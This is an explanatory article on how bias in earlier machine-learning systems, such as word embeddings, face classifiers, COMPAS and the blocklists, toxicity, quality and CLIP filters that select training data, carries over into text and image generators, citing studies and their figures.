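# How Bias in Earlier Machine Learning Systems Carries Over into Generative Models

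## Earlier systems, generative models and three ways bias can carry over

Bias in machine learning is a systematic tendency to serve, judge or portray some groups of people worse than others. During the 2010s, researchers documented bias by race, gender, dialect and region in software that sorted, ranked and made predictions. Generative models, which produce text and images, now show many of the same biases. Some of the resemblance arises because the older systems helped to build the newer ones or still run inside them. The rest arises independently of the older systems, because both kinds of software learned from similar material or people gave them the same job. The cause matters because a repair that works in one case can do nothing in another.

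### What the systems do

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter does this with email, and face analysis software does it when it labels a photograph "male" or "female". A ranker puts items in order, as a search engine does with web pages. A predictive system estimates the chance of some event, such as a borrower failing to repay a loan. These types overlap (a predictive system becomes a classifier once somebody picks a cutoff for "high risk"), but they all output only a label, an order or a number. Here, an earlier system is any of these that existed before a given generative model, whether or not anyone used it to build that model.

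A generative model produces new content. It learns the distribution of its training data, which means roughly what tends to occur with what and how often, and then produces text or images that fit the pattern. Developers usually build one in stages:

1. **Collection.** They gather text or images, mostly from the web.
2. **Filtering.** A filter, which is a classifier or a simple rule, keeps some of the documents or images and drops the rest.
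3. **Pretraining.** The model learns from what remains. The result is a base model, from which developers make other models.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The base model trains further on a smaller, chosen dataset.
5. **Scoring with a reward model.** A separate model scores outputs as a stand-in for human preference, and the scores steer more training.
6. **Deployment with retrieval.** When a user asks something, a search component fetches documents and the generative model writes its answer with their help.

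Not every model goes through all six, and developers repeat or reorder some of them. Older kinds of system are used throughout the process. Many filters are classifiers, a reward model is a predictive system whose target is human approval, and retrieval needs a ranker. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, describes how training data brought social inequalities into the chatbots of the early 2020s, filters treated some language as more acceptable than other language, and feedback from paid workers then suppressed part of the result.

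### Two senses of bias, two kinds of harm

"Bias" can mean unequal performance or treatment across groups, where a system makes more mistakes about one group or gives its members worse outcomes than similar people in other groups. It can also mean stereotyped association, where a system links a group with a trait or role, such as women with nursing.

Stereotyped associations and unequal error rates can occur separately. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that most fairness tests for large language models (generative models of text) measure associations, such as whether the tone of a completion changes with the race or gender of the person it describes. A model could pass every such test and still fail a stricter standard, such as equal error rates for each group when an employer uses it to assess applicants. A face classifier can also fail on darker-skinned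 women without any stereotype being involved, simply because it saw few of them in training.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds something from people, such as a job, a loan or release on bail. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays people. Zajko's examples of representational harm include stereotyping, leaving out certain kinds of people, and treating differences between groups as essential.

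Judging whether output is biased requires a baseline, meaning a distribution or treatment to compare it with. Princeton University's *Biased bots* reported that software associated men with careers, and added that 77% of computer programmers in the United States were men. Software that mirrors such a figure is biased relative to a workforce with equal numbers of men and women, but not relative to the current workforce.

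### What researchers found in the earlier systems

#### Word embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, text or image, so that similar items lie close together. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular set of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word, which the word2vec program had learned from Google News articles. Differences between these lists capture relationships between words, which lets a program solve analogies. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

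To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 word pairs related to each other as "she" is to "he", and asked ten American crowd workers whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers said yes for 29 of the pairs, including nurse and surgeon, even though the embedding was trained on professional journalism. Counting phrases would not have revealed this pattern, because "male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", presumably since writers mention what they find unusual. The embedding still places "nurse" nearer to "female" because the training method uses the whole range of contexts in which a word appears.

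Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether embeddings contain the same associations as people. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair concepts, and psychologists take faster pairing as a sign of stronger association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with closeness between embeddings from GloVe, another widely used program, trained on 840 billion words from the web. The results matched those from people, with flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, women's names closer than men's to family words, and African American names closer than European American names to unpleasant words. The study raises the possibility that exposure to ordinary language is enough to produce such associations in people too, though it does not test that. Translation software already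 showed the practical consequences of bias. Princeton University recounted that Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

#### Face analysis

The best-known evidence of unequal performance comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested three commercial gender classification programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and grouped the results by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

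An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this, and so would the test sets then in use. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of the people in one of them, Adience. The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) still lists higher error rates for people of colour among the problems of facial recognition.

#### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called it biased against Black defendants. The accompanying analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

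| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied by pointing to the positive predictive value. A high score meant about the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one, so in the company's view the tool was fair. Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that could be, with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

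FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose that in both groups 60% of people with high scores reoffend and the tool gives low scores to 35% of reoffenders. A base rate of 51% then gives a false positive rate of 45%, while a base rate of 39% gives 28%. If the base rates differ but PPV is the same in both groups, the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

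*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a parallel result for the scores themselves. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance in both groups, the scores within each group must add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Given that constraint, the average score among reoffenders and the average score among non-reoffenders can both match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

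Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had inflated the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high. The mistake also changed the predictive values, but it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its case.

Nobody observes reoffending directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that validation studies usually count re-arrests or new convictions, which depend on police resources as well as on crime. These tools leave race out of their inputs, but this does not solve the problem, because permitted inputs such as age correlate with race in American criminal records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that re-arrest data magnify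 racial disparities and that models such as COMPAS then worsen the bias already in the data.

That second step is amplification, in which a model shows a stronger disparity or association than the data it learned from. It also occurs outside criminal justice. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier work in which image-labelling models showed more gender bias than their training sets.

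### Three routes into a generative model

Similar biases can reach a generative model in three ways.

**An earlier system helps build or run the generative model.** The earlier system may filter the training data, write some of it, score outputs, or fetch documents for the finished model. It may also be built into the model as an encoder, a trained component that turns text or images into embeddings. CLIP, an image-text model with biases of its own, is often used this way. The mechanism is older than generative models. Buolamwini and Gebru describe how the makers of MegaFace, a collection of a million face images, used a face detector to select the pictures. If a detector misses certain faces more often, the collection will contain fewer of them, and so will the training data of any model that later uses it.

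**Both systems learn from similar data.** Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GloVe embedding, which was trained with a different algorithm and on web pages instead of news. They placed occupations on a scale from "she" to "he" in each embedding, and the two orderings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Neither embedding had learned from the other, so the most likely explanation is that English text contains much the same associations wherever it is collected. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, concludes more generally that any system trained on human language will absorb human biases.

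**Bias can carry over when a generative model is given an old task along with its records and labels.** Anthis and colleagues describe studies in which researchers give a language model a conventional prediction task and ask for the conventional output, such as a yes or no. An employer does something similar when using a chatbot to screen CVs, and may give it past hiring decisions as examples. If re-arrest is a distorted measure of crime, it is still distorted when a language model predicts it.

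Only the use of an earlier system as a component or a source of data is inheritance in the strict sense. The test is counterfactual. Inherited bias is bias that would be smaller or absent had a particular earlier system been different. One can write it as a subtraction:

inherited bias = bias of the model built with system E − bias of the same model built with E′

E′ is a replacement for the earlier system E that lacks the disparity in question, with everything else held fixed. If two systems merely learned from similar data, replacing E with E′ would not change the disparity in the later system. For example, GloVe would still have placed the same occupations nearer to "she" if nobody had ever trained word2vec on Google News. This is shared-cause bias. A close match between an old system and a new one is not evidence against it, because a shared cause also predicts a close match.

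A generative model that takes over a task from an earlier system normally inherits no bias from that system either, because police and hiring records would exist without the software that used them. An exception arises from what statisticians call the selective labels problem. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases that defendant. If a risk score influenced the release decision, it also influenced which outcomes entered the records, so a later model trained on those records inherits some of the tool's influence. This effect is probably small in criminal justice, since the evidence Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review suggests that risk tools have changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most. It could be larger wherever people follow the software more closely.

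The subtraction also doesn't necessarily account for all of a model's bias. To limit bias, the makers of IJB-A, a face dataset that the US government released in 2015, avoided face detectors. Buolamwini and Gebru still found that 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin. A detector might have made the skew worse, but avoiding one could not correct the choice of which public figures to include.

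The choice of remedy depends on how the bias carried over. Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a correction for embeddings that finds the direction separating pairs such as "she" and "he", then removes that component from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Crowd workers found fewer stereotypes in the corrected embedding. Any program that uses this embedding can benefit, but the correction does not help a language model trained separately on the same news articles. Its developers have to change the data or the training instead.

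When an old task has bad labels, the first step is to improve the labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which depend less than re-arrest does on where police make arrests. Replacing COMPAS with a language model while keeping re-arrest as the target would not remove that dependence.

Even when a generative model does inherit bias from an earlier system and developers fix the component responsible, they still need to test the finished model. Anthis and colleagues argue that components that each meet a fairness standard separately can violate it once developers combine them.

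## Classifiers that select the text a language model learns from

Before training a language model, developers discard most of the text they collect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. Nobody could read that much text, so software makes nearly all of the choices, and some of that software was made for other purposes. One widely used list of forbidden words originally kept a search engine from suggesting obscene queries. If a tool like this removes one group's writing more often than another's, the language model has less of that group's writing to learn from.

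### From web crawl to training set

Many pipelines begin with language identification. A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below a cutoff. For FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the cutoff was 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Simple rules then remove pages that are very short or repetitive. One rule requires a page to have at least two uses of everyday words like "the", "of" and "with". In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), that rule alone kept about half of the tokens in a raw web collection.

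Other filters remove offensive material. A blocklist drops any page that contains a listed word or comes from a listed address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the adult-content filter for OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. The filter is based on a list of about 3.7 million entries used mostly to control internet access in schools. A toxicity classifier learns from online comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable, then gives each page a score. The best-known one is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. There is no standard method. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 papers and model reports, identifies eight strategies just for filtering harmful text.

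A quality classifier needs examples of good text and of ordinary text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its ordinary examples were random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier learned to tell the two sets apart by their words, so it rated a page higher the more it resembled the good examples.

Newer pipelines use a language model to rate quality, so an older language model partly determines what a new one learns. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Meta's Llama 3 rated pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The developers trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the ratings, used it to score the rest of the corpus, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which total 1.3 trillion tokens. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) calls classifier-based quality filtering a cornerstone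 of several prominent datasets.

### How unequal pass rates compound

A filter's pass rate for a group is the fraction of the group's documents that it keeps. Suppose a collection holds N documents, and a group wrote a share s of them. A filter keeps a fraction a of the group's documents and a fraction b of everyone else's. That leaves N × s × a documents by the group and N × (1 − s) × b by others. Dividing the one by the other gives the group's odds in the filtered data:

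new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × (a / b)

The odds before filtering were s / (1 − s), so the filter multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates. Each group's share therefore changes only if the pass rates differ, however strict or lenient the filter is. For example, a filter that discards 99% of each group's documents leaves the shares unchanged. When documents go through several filters in turn, the ratios multiply.

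Suppose a hypothetical group wrote 10% of the documents, so the odds that a given document is theirs are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Three successive filters each keep the group's documents at 0.8 times the rate for everyone else's. The odds fall to 0.111 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.057, a share of about 5.4%. Each filter has a modest effect (the first lowers the share from 10% to 8.2%), but together they cut the share nearly in half.

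The formula works only if each pass rate is measured on the documents that reach that filter. Audits usually run filters separately on the same raw text, and multiplying those pass rates can overstate the total effect. If all three filters in the example remove the same documents, the later two have nothing left to remove and the share stays at 8.2%.

### Language identification and blocklists

Language identification also removes some English text, even though it sounds like the most neutral step. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, extracted the creators' locations, occupations and interests from those pages, and ran ten language and quality filters, one at a time, on another page from each site. Discarding the roughly 5% of pages that scored lowest on CLD2, a language classifier, removed pages from Eastern Asia at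 2.4 times the rate of pages from Northern Europe.

Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained many foreign names of people, products and places, which the classifiers misidentified as another language. Topic also lowered scores, since many East Asian sites sold industrial equipment, and such pages scored low in general. After Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, Asian pages still had the lowest scores on every language classifier they tested. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

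The 2.4 figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it compares removal rates and CLD2 removed few pages. If a filter drops 10% of one group's pages and 4% of another's, the first group's removal rate is 2.5 times the second's, but its pass rate is 0.94 times the second's, so the groups' shares of the remaining pages barely change.

Blocklists can have a much larger effect. Google researchers built C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl, for a model called T5, and many developers have reused it. The researchers dropped every page containing a word from the search-engine list. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using a classifier that predicts a document's variety of English. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American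 Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. It removed 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. AAL documents therefore passed the blocklist at 0.62 times the rate of white-aligned documents (0.58 / 0.938), a slightly larger effect than that of two of the invented filters in a row.

The list was meant to remove offensive language, but it also removed other material. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the team read, 22% of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay"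 were neither offensive nor sexual.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list again, along with a slur list and two classifiers, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The slur list flagged the first group less often than the second, at 3.5% against 5.7%. The sample included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these figures are not ordinary flag rates and can't go into the formula above. Some of the results by region are also hard to interpret. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences with Central American mentions, against 8.1% for one of the classifiers, but a region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis, so a figure this extreme may come from a narrow set of pages.

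In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate could be lower. The study also tested three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs, and found that they too flagged mentions of transgender people more often. A guardrail may therefore block a subject that filters have already made less common in the training data.

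### What "quality" measures

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this test because they belong to one genre but come from very different places. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

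Each of these effects was modest. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, all the demographic factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style made a bigger difference to individual articles. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

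The filter's scores also had little to do with other measures of good writing. News outlets with good and bad records on factual accuracy got similar scores. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that choosing any text as the standard of quality means adopting a language ideology, sociolinguists' term for common and often unspoken beliefs about which ways of using language are better. This can happen even if the people who choose the examples have no opinion about dialect. In an open replica of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. A classifier trained on such examples gives high scores to edited, impersonal prose, which some groups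 have far more opportunity than others to publish.

A developer could reply that a model meant to answer factual questions should learn from encyclopedias and newspapers. Gururangan and colleagues accept that the right choice of text depends on the model's purpose, but they object to calling the selected text general-purpose, because they think no corpus can be. Their objection seems right for chatbots, whose makers expect people to write in every style.

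The results of Lucy and colleagues support the view that these classifiers mostly sort by topic. When a GPT-3-style filter discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of the pages by home inspectors. A filter that used only Reddit-linked pages as its good examples gave top scores to many pages by game developers and data scientists, while one based on Wikipedia gave top scores to many by sopranos and conductors. The researchers had expected organisations, which have professional editors, to score higher than individuals, but nearly every filter scored individuals higher.

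When a language model rates the text, a written instruction replaces the sample of good text, but style can still affect the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewording a text to resemble Wikipedia raised its educational rating and could get it past the filter. The instruction can also be too vague. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that ratings of overall quality were inconsistent, so the developers asked about narrower properties, such as educational value. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) acknowledges that the rating model's own training introduces some bias into the labels, which the developers partly corrected by hand.

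### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined newer corpora and filters for their treatment of AAL. They ran the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues over 12 open training corpora, eight of them in full and four by sampling, and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. Some of the results were:

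| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (relatively little filtering) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu (FineWeb pages with high educational ratings) | 0.0009% |

The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain. It has a margin of 0.09 percentage points either way, and the document counts printed beside it give about 0.39%. On either figure, AAL is rare even where there has been little filtering, so filters can't be the only reason. Much AAL is speech that nobody writes down or publishes on a website.

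The table allows two rough estimates of relative pass rates. Based on the underlying counts, documents labelled AAL passed the C4 blocklist at about 0.68 times the rate of all others, near the 0.62 from Dodge and colleagues. FineWeb-Edu consists of FineWeb pages that passed the educational classifier, and comparing the AAL shares of the two datasets gives a pass rate for documents labelled AAL of about 0.03 times the rate for the rest. If that is even approximately right, a modern quality filter can reduce a group's share far more than the old blocklist did.

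But the "AAL" label often doesn't match what these documents contain. Three native speakers of AAL checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found identifiable features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. These speakers read only texts that the classifier had picked out, so their work doesn't measure how much AAL it missed.

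The annotators found AAL features in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of the texts they doubted looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAL shared passages with hip hop lyrics. The blocklist also changed how common particular features were. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was among the most common AAL features in the unfiltered text but was much less prominent in C4.

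Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts labelled AAL and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL texts lower average scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their standard for good writing. The share of texts that pass a filter also depends on where developers set the cutoff, so it can't be determined from average scores alone.

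A further problem with this test is that it used texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which annotators confirmed AAL least often in C4. Some of the low scores may be a reasonable response to keyword lists. Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on better sources, including transcripts of conversations between AAL speakers, and 11 of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above both tweets and lyrics. But that experiment compared kinds of AAL with each other, not with White Mainstream English. Running the filters on matched transcripts of both varieties would give a much clearer answer.

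### Toxicity classifiers and the models they clean

Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless African American Language (AAL) and to harmless mentions of minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, draw on work by Sap and colleagues (2019) and Dixon and colleagues (2018) to explain why. The crowd workers who label comments are often unfamiliar with AAL and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are disproportionately common in the abusive examples. A classifier trained on these examples learns to treat the dialect or the word as a sign of toxicity.

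Xu and colleagues tested whether this carries over by making GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, less toxic in four ways. They trained it further on non-toxic comments, steered it with a toxicity classifier, steered it with a second language model, and generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. For the first three methods, they measured perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. Steering with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities.

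Each AAL tweet in the experiment had a white-aligned counterpart with the same meaning, so a difference in subject can't explain the results. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAL tweets as on the white-aligned ones. Under extreme steering by the second model, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers also found that all the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in AAL.

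In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of filtering text before pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on C4, with and without a further filter based on Perspective API. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Given a harmless prompt and 25 attempts, the model trained without the further filter produced at least one text that Perspective rated toxic 44% of the time, compared with 17% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered text.

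Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text, but not equally. It widened an existing gap by worsening predictions more for AAL tweets than for white-aligned ones, which the unfiltered model already predicted better. It also introduced new disparities. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among texts about different ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and filtering worsened predictions for them the most.

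It is less clear whether users would notice, because human raters saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the outputs were. They also found completions of AAL and white-aligned prompts about equally toxic, but Perspective gave the AAL completions higher toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5. A biased classifier can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training data, and developers who use the same classifier to filter and evaluate may not discover the problem.

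### What filtering achieves, and the missing comparison

Developers filter because it usually produces better models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently prepared data for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering by an average of 2.5%, even though it left less text to learn from. More recent studies also found improvements. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), accuracy was 6% higher with the highest-quality data than with the lowest. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, removing poor lines from web pages improved accuracy and made training more efficient.

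Filtering has drawbacks and limits. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters made models less toxic but also worse at question answering and at recognising toxic text. Quality filters made models better at both tasks but also more toxic. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data, which weakens the argument for very strict filters.

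Deas and colleagues note that the usual tests of language understanding, which draw on sources such as academic exams, are unlikely to contain AAL. A filter could remove every AAL document without lowering the benchmark scores that developers use to choose it, so good scores are almost no evidence that a filter is harmless to AAL speakers.

Developers should not necessarily add as much AAL as they can find. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English, and they warn that collecting more text without a community's consent can harm its privacy. A model may need to understand AAL well without imitating it. Many of the C4 texts were lyrics, spam or imitation, so switching off a filter would be a poor way to teach a model that understanding.

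Very few studies train matched models to measure how a filter's bias affects their output. Longpre and colleagues had suitable models but did not compare dialects. Deas and colleagues and Stranisci and colleagues examined text and filters but did not train language models on the filtered text. Welbl and colleagues came closest in 2021, but their models were tiny by current standards. Their comparison also did not isolate the effect of removing AAL, because a model trained without the filter has more data overall and more toxic data, as well as more AAL.

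A better experiment would keep the filter and remove only the disparity in its pass rates. One model would learn from the documents that the ordinary filter selects, and the other from an equal number of documents chosen by the same filter, with separate cutoffs that give AAL and White Mainstream English the same pass rate. The difference in how well the two models handle AAL would be the inherited bias. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison after fine-tuning, because later training could shrink or enlarge the difference, including through reward models that may have their own dialect biases.

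## Classifiers that select the images an image generator learns from

In 2022 OpenAI published a comparison of two image generators, one trained on a full collection of captioned images and the other on the same collection after sexual and violent images were filtered out. For some prompts, the model trained on the filtered collection generated fewer images of women. Research on text filters mostly lacks comparisons like this. Developers also filter images by how attractive they are and how well they match their captions, often using CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, for both purposes.

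### How CLIP filtering works

Captions for web images usually come from alt text, a description meant for people who cannot see the picture, but much of it is useless as a caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt text and others had only a word like "blank". Many website owners write alt text to attract search engines, not to describe the image.

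CLIP turns an image into one embedding and a text into another. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, so that each image's embedding would lie close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A CLIP filter uses this in three steps:

1. Compute the embedding u of the image and the embedding v of the caption.
2. Compute their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
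3. Discard the pair if the similarity is below a cutoff.

The CLIP similarity cutoff was 0.3 for LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million pairs, and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of the larger LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, keeps the top 30% of pairs, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. A cutoff is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. The developers chose their cutoffs to improve later test results, such as accuracy at classifying photographs.

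Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned from images selected in this way. OpenAI had not designed CLIP as a filter, and its documentation for the model listed any deployed use as out of scope.

### Whose images pass

Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared pass rates between demographic groups. The pairs have no demographic labels, so they inferred the groups from words in the captions, from face analysis software, and from the language and location of the source.

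Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions that mentioned other identities. The blocklist for the text corpus C4 had a similar effect, but CLIP has no list of forbidden words and was not trained to detect offensive material.

To measure the effect on gender, the researchers used about 11,000 images in which Amazon's Rekognition software found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that is already scarce loses proportionally more. Among the youngest faces, however, female faces were more common and more likely to pass the filter, while men had the advantage at older ages.

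The results look different when measured by captions. Image-caption pairs that mentioned "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. These captions are in English and describe a person, which probably helps the pairs pass. Many pictures of women have captions that use neither word, so counting words covers different images than counting faces.

The filter sometimes kept less common groups at higher rates. White faces made up 66.8% of the single-face images, but the filter kept Black faces at the highest rate, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces. These results call for some caution because the researchers sorted faces by race using CLIP's own embeddings, so a flaw in CLIP could affect the grouping as well as the filtering.

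The skew by language was much larger than the skew by gender. English captions made up 35.5% of the total before filtering, and 48% of them passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, English must have made up about 57% of what remained. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates, and sites in non-Western countries generally had low ones. CLIP was trained on English captions, so its scores are a poor measure of whether a Hindi caption is accurate. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gaps between countries shrank but did not always disappear.

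The filter also favoured some stereotyped combinations. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned a man than a woman, and the opposite was true of "queen" and "girl". A dataset could therefore have equal numbers of men and women and still show them in more stereotyped roles than the raw web does.

None of this proves that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Pictures of some groups may come more often from sites with careless alt text, and even a filter that assessed captions perfectly would reject the badly captioned ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the disparity still matters because it changes what later models learn from.

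### What filtered pairs do to a model

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested the effect of filtering on encoders, which recognise images but do not generate them. They trained encoders on three sets of 5 billion English image-text pairs, one filtered with CLIP, one filtered with a different classifier, and one sampled at random. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on standard benchmarks, which mostly show Western scenes. Both filtered sets gave worse results than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from many countries. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

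Models trained on unfiltered data can also be biased. When Wang and colleagues trained encoders on up to 100 billion image-text pairs without quality filters, the encoders matched a random image to the label "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time.

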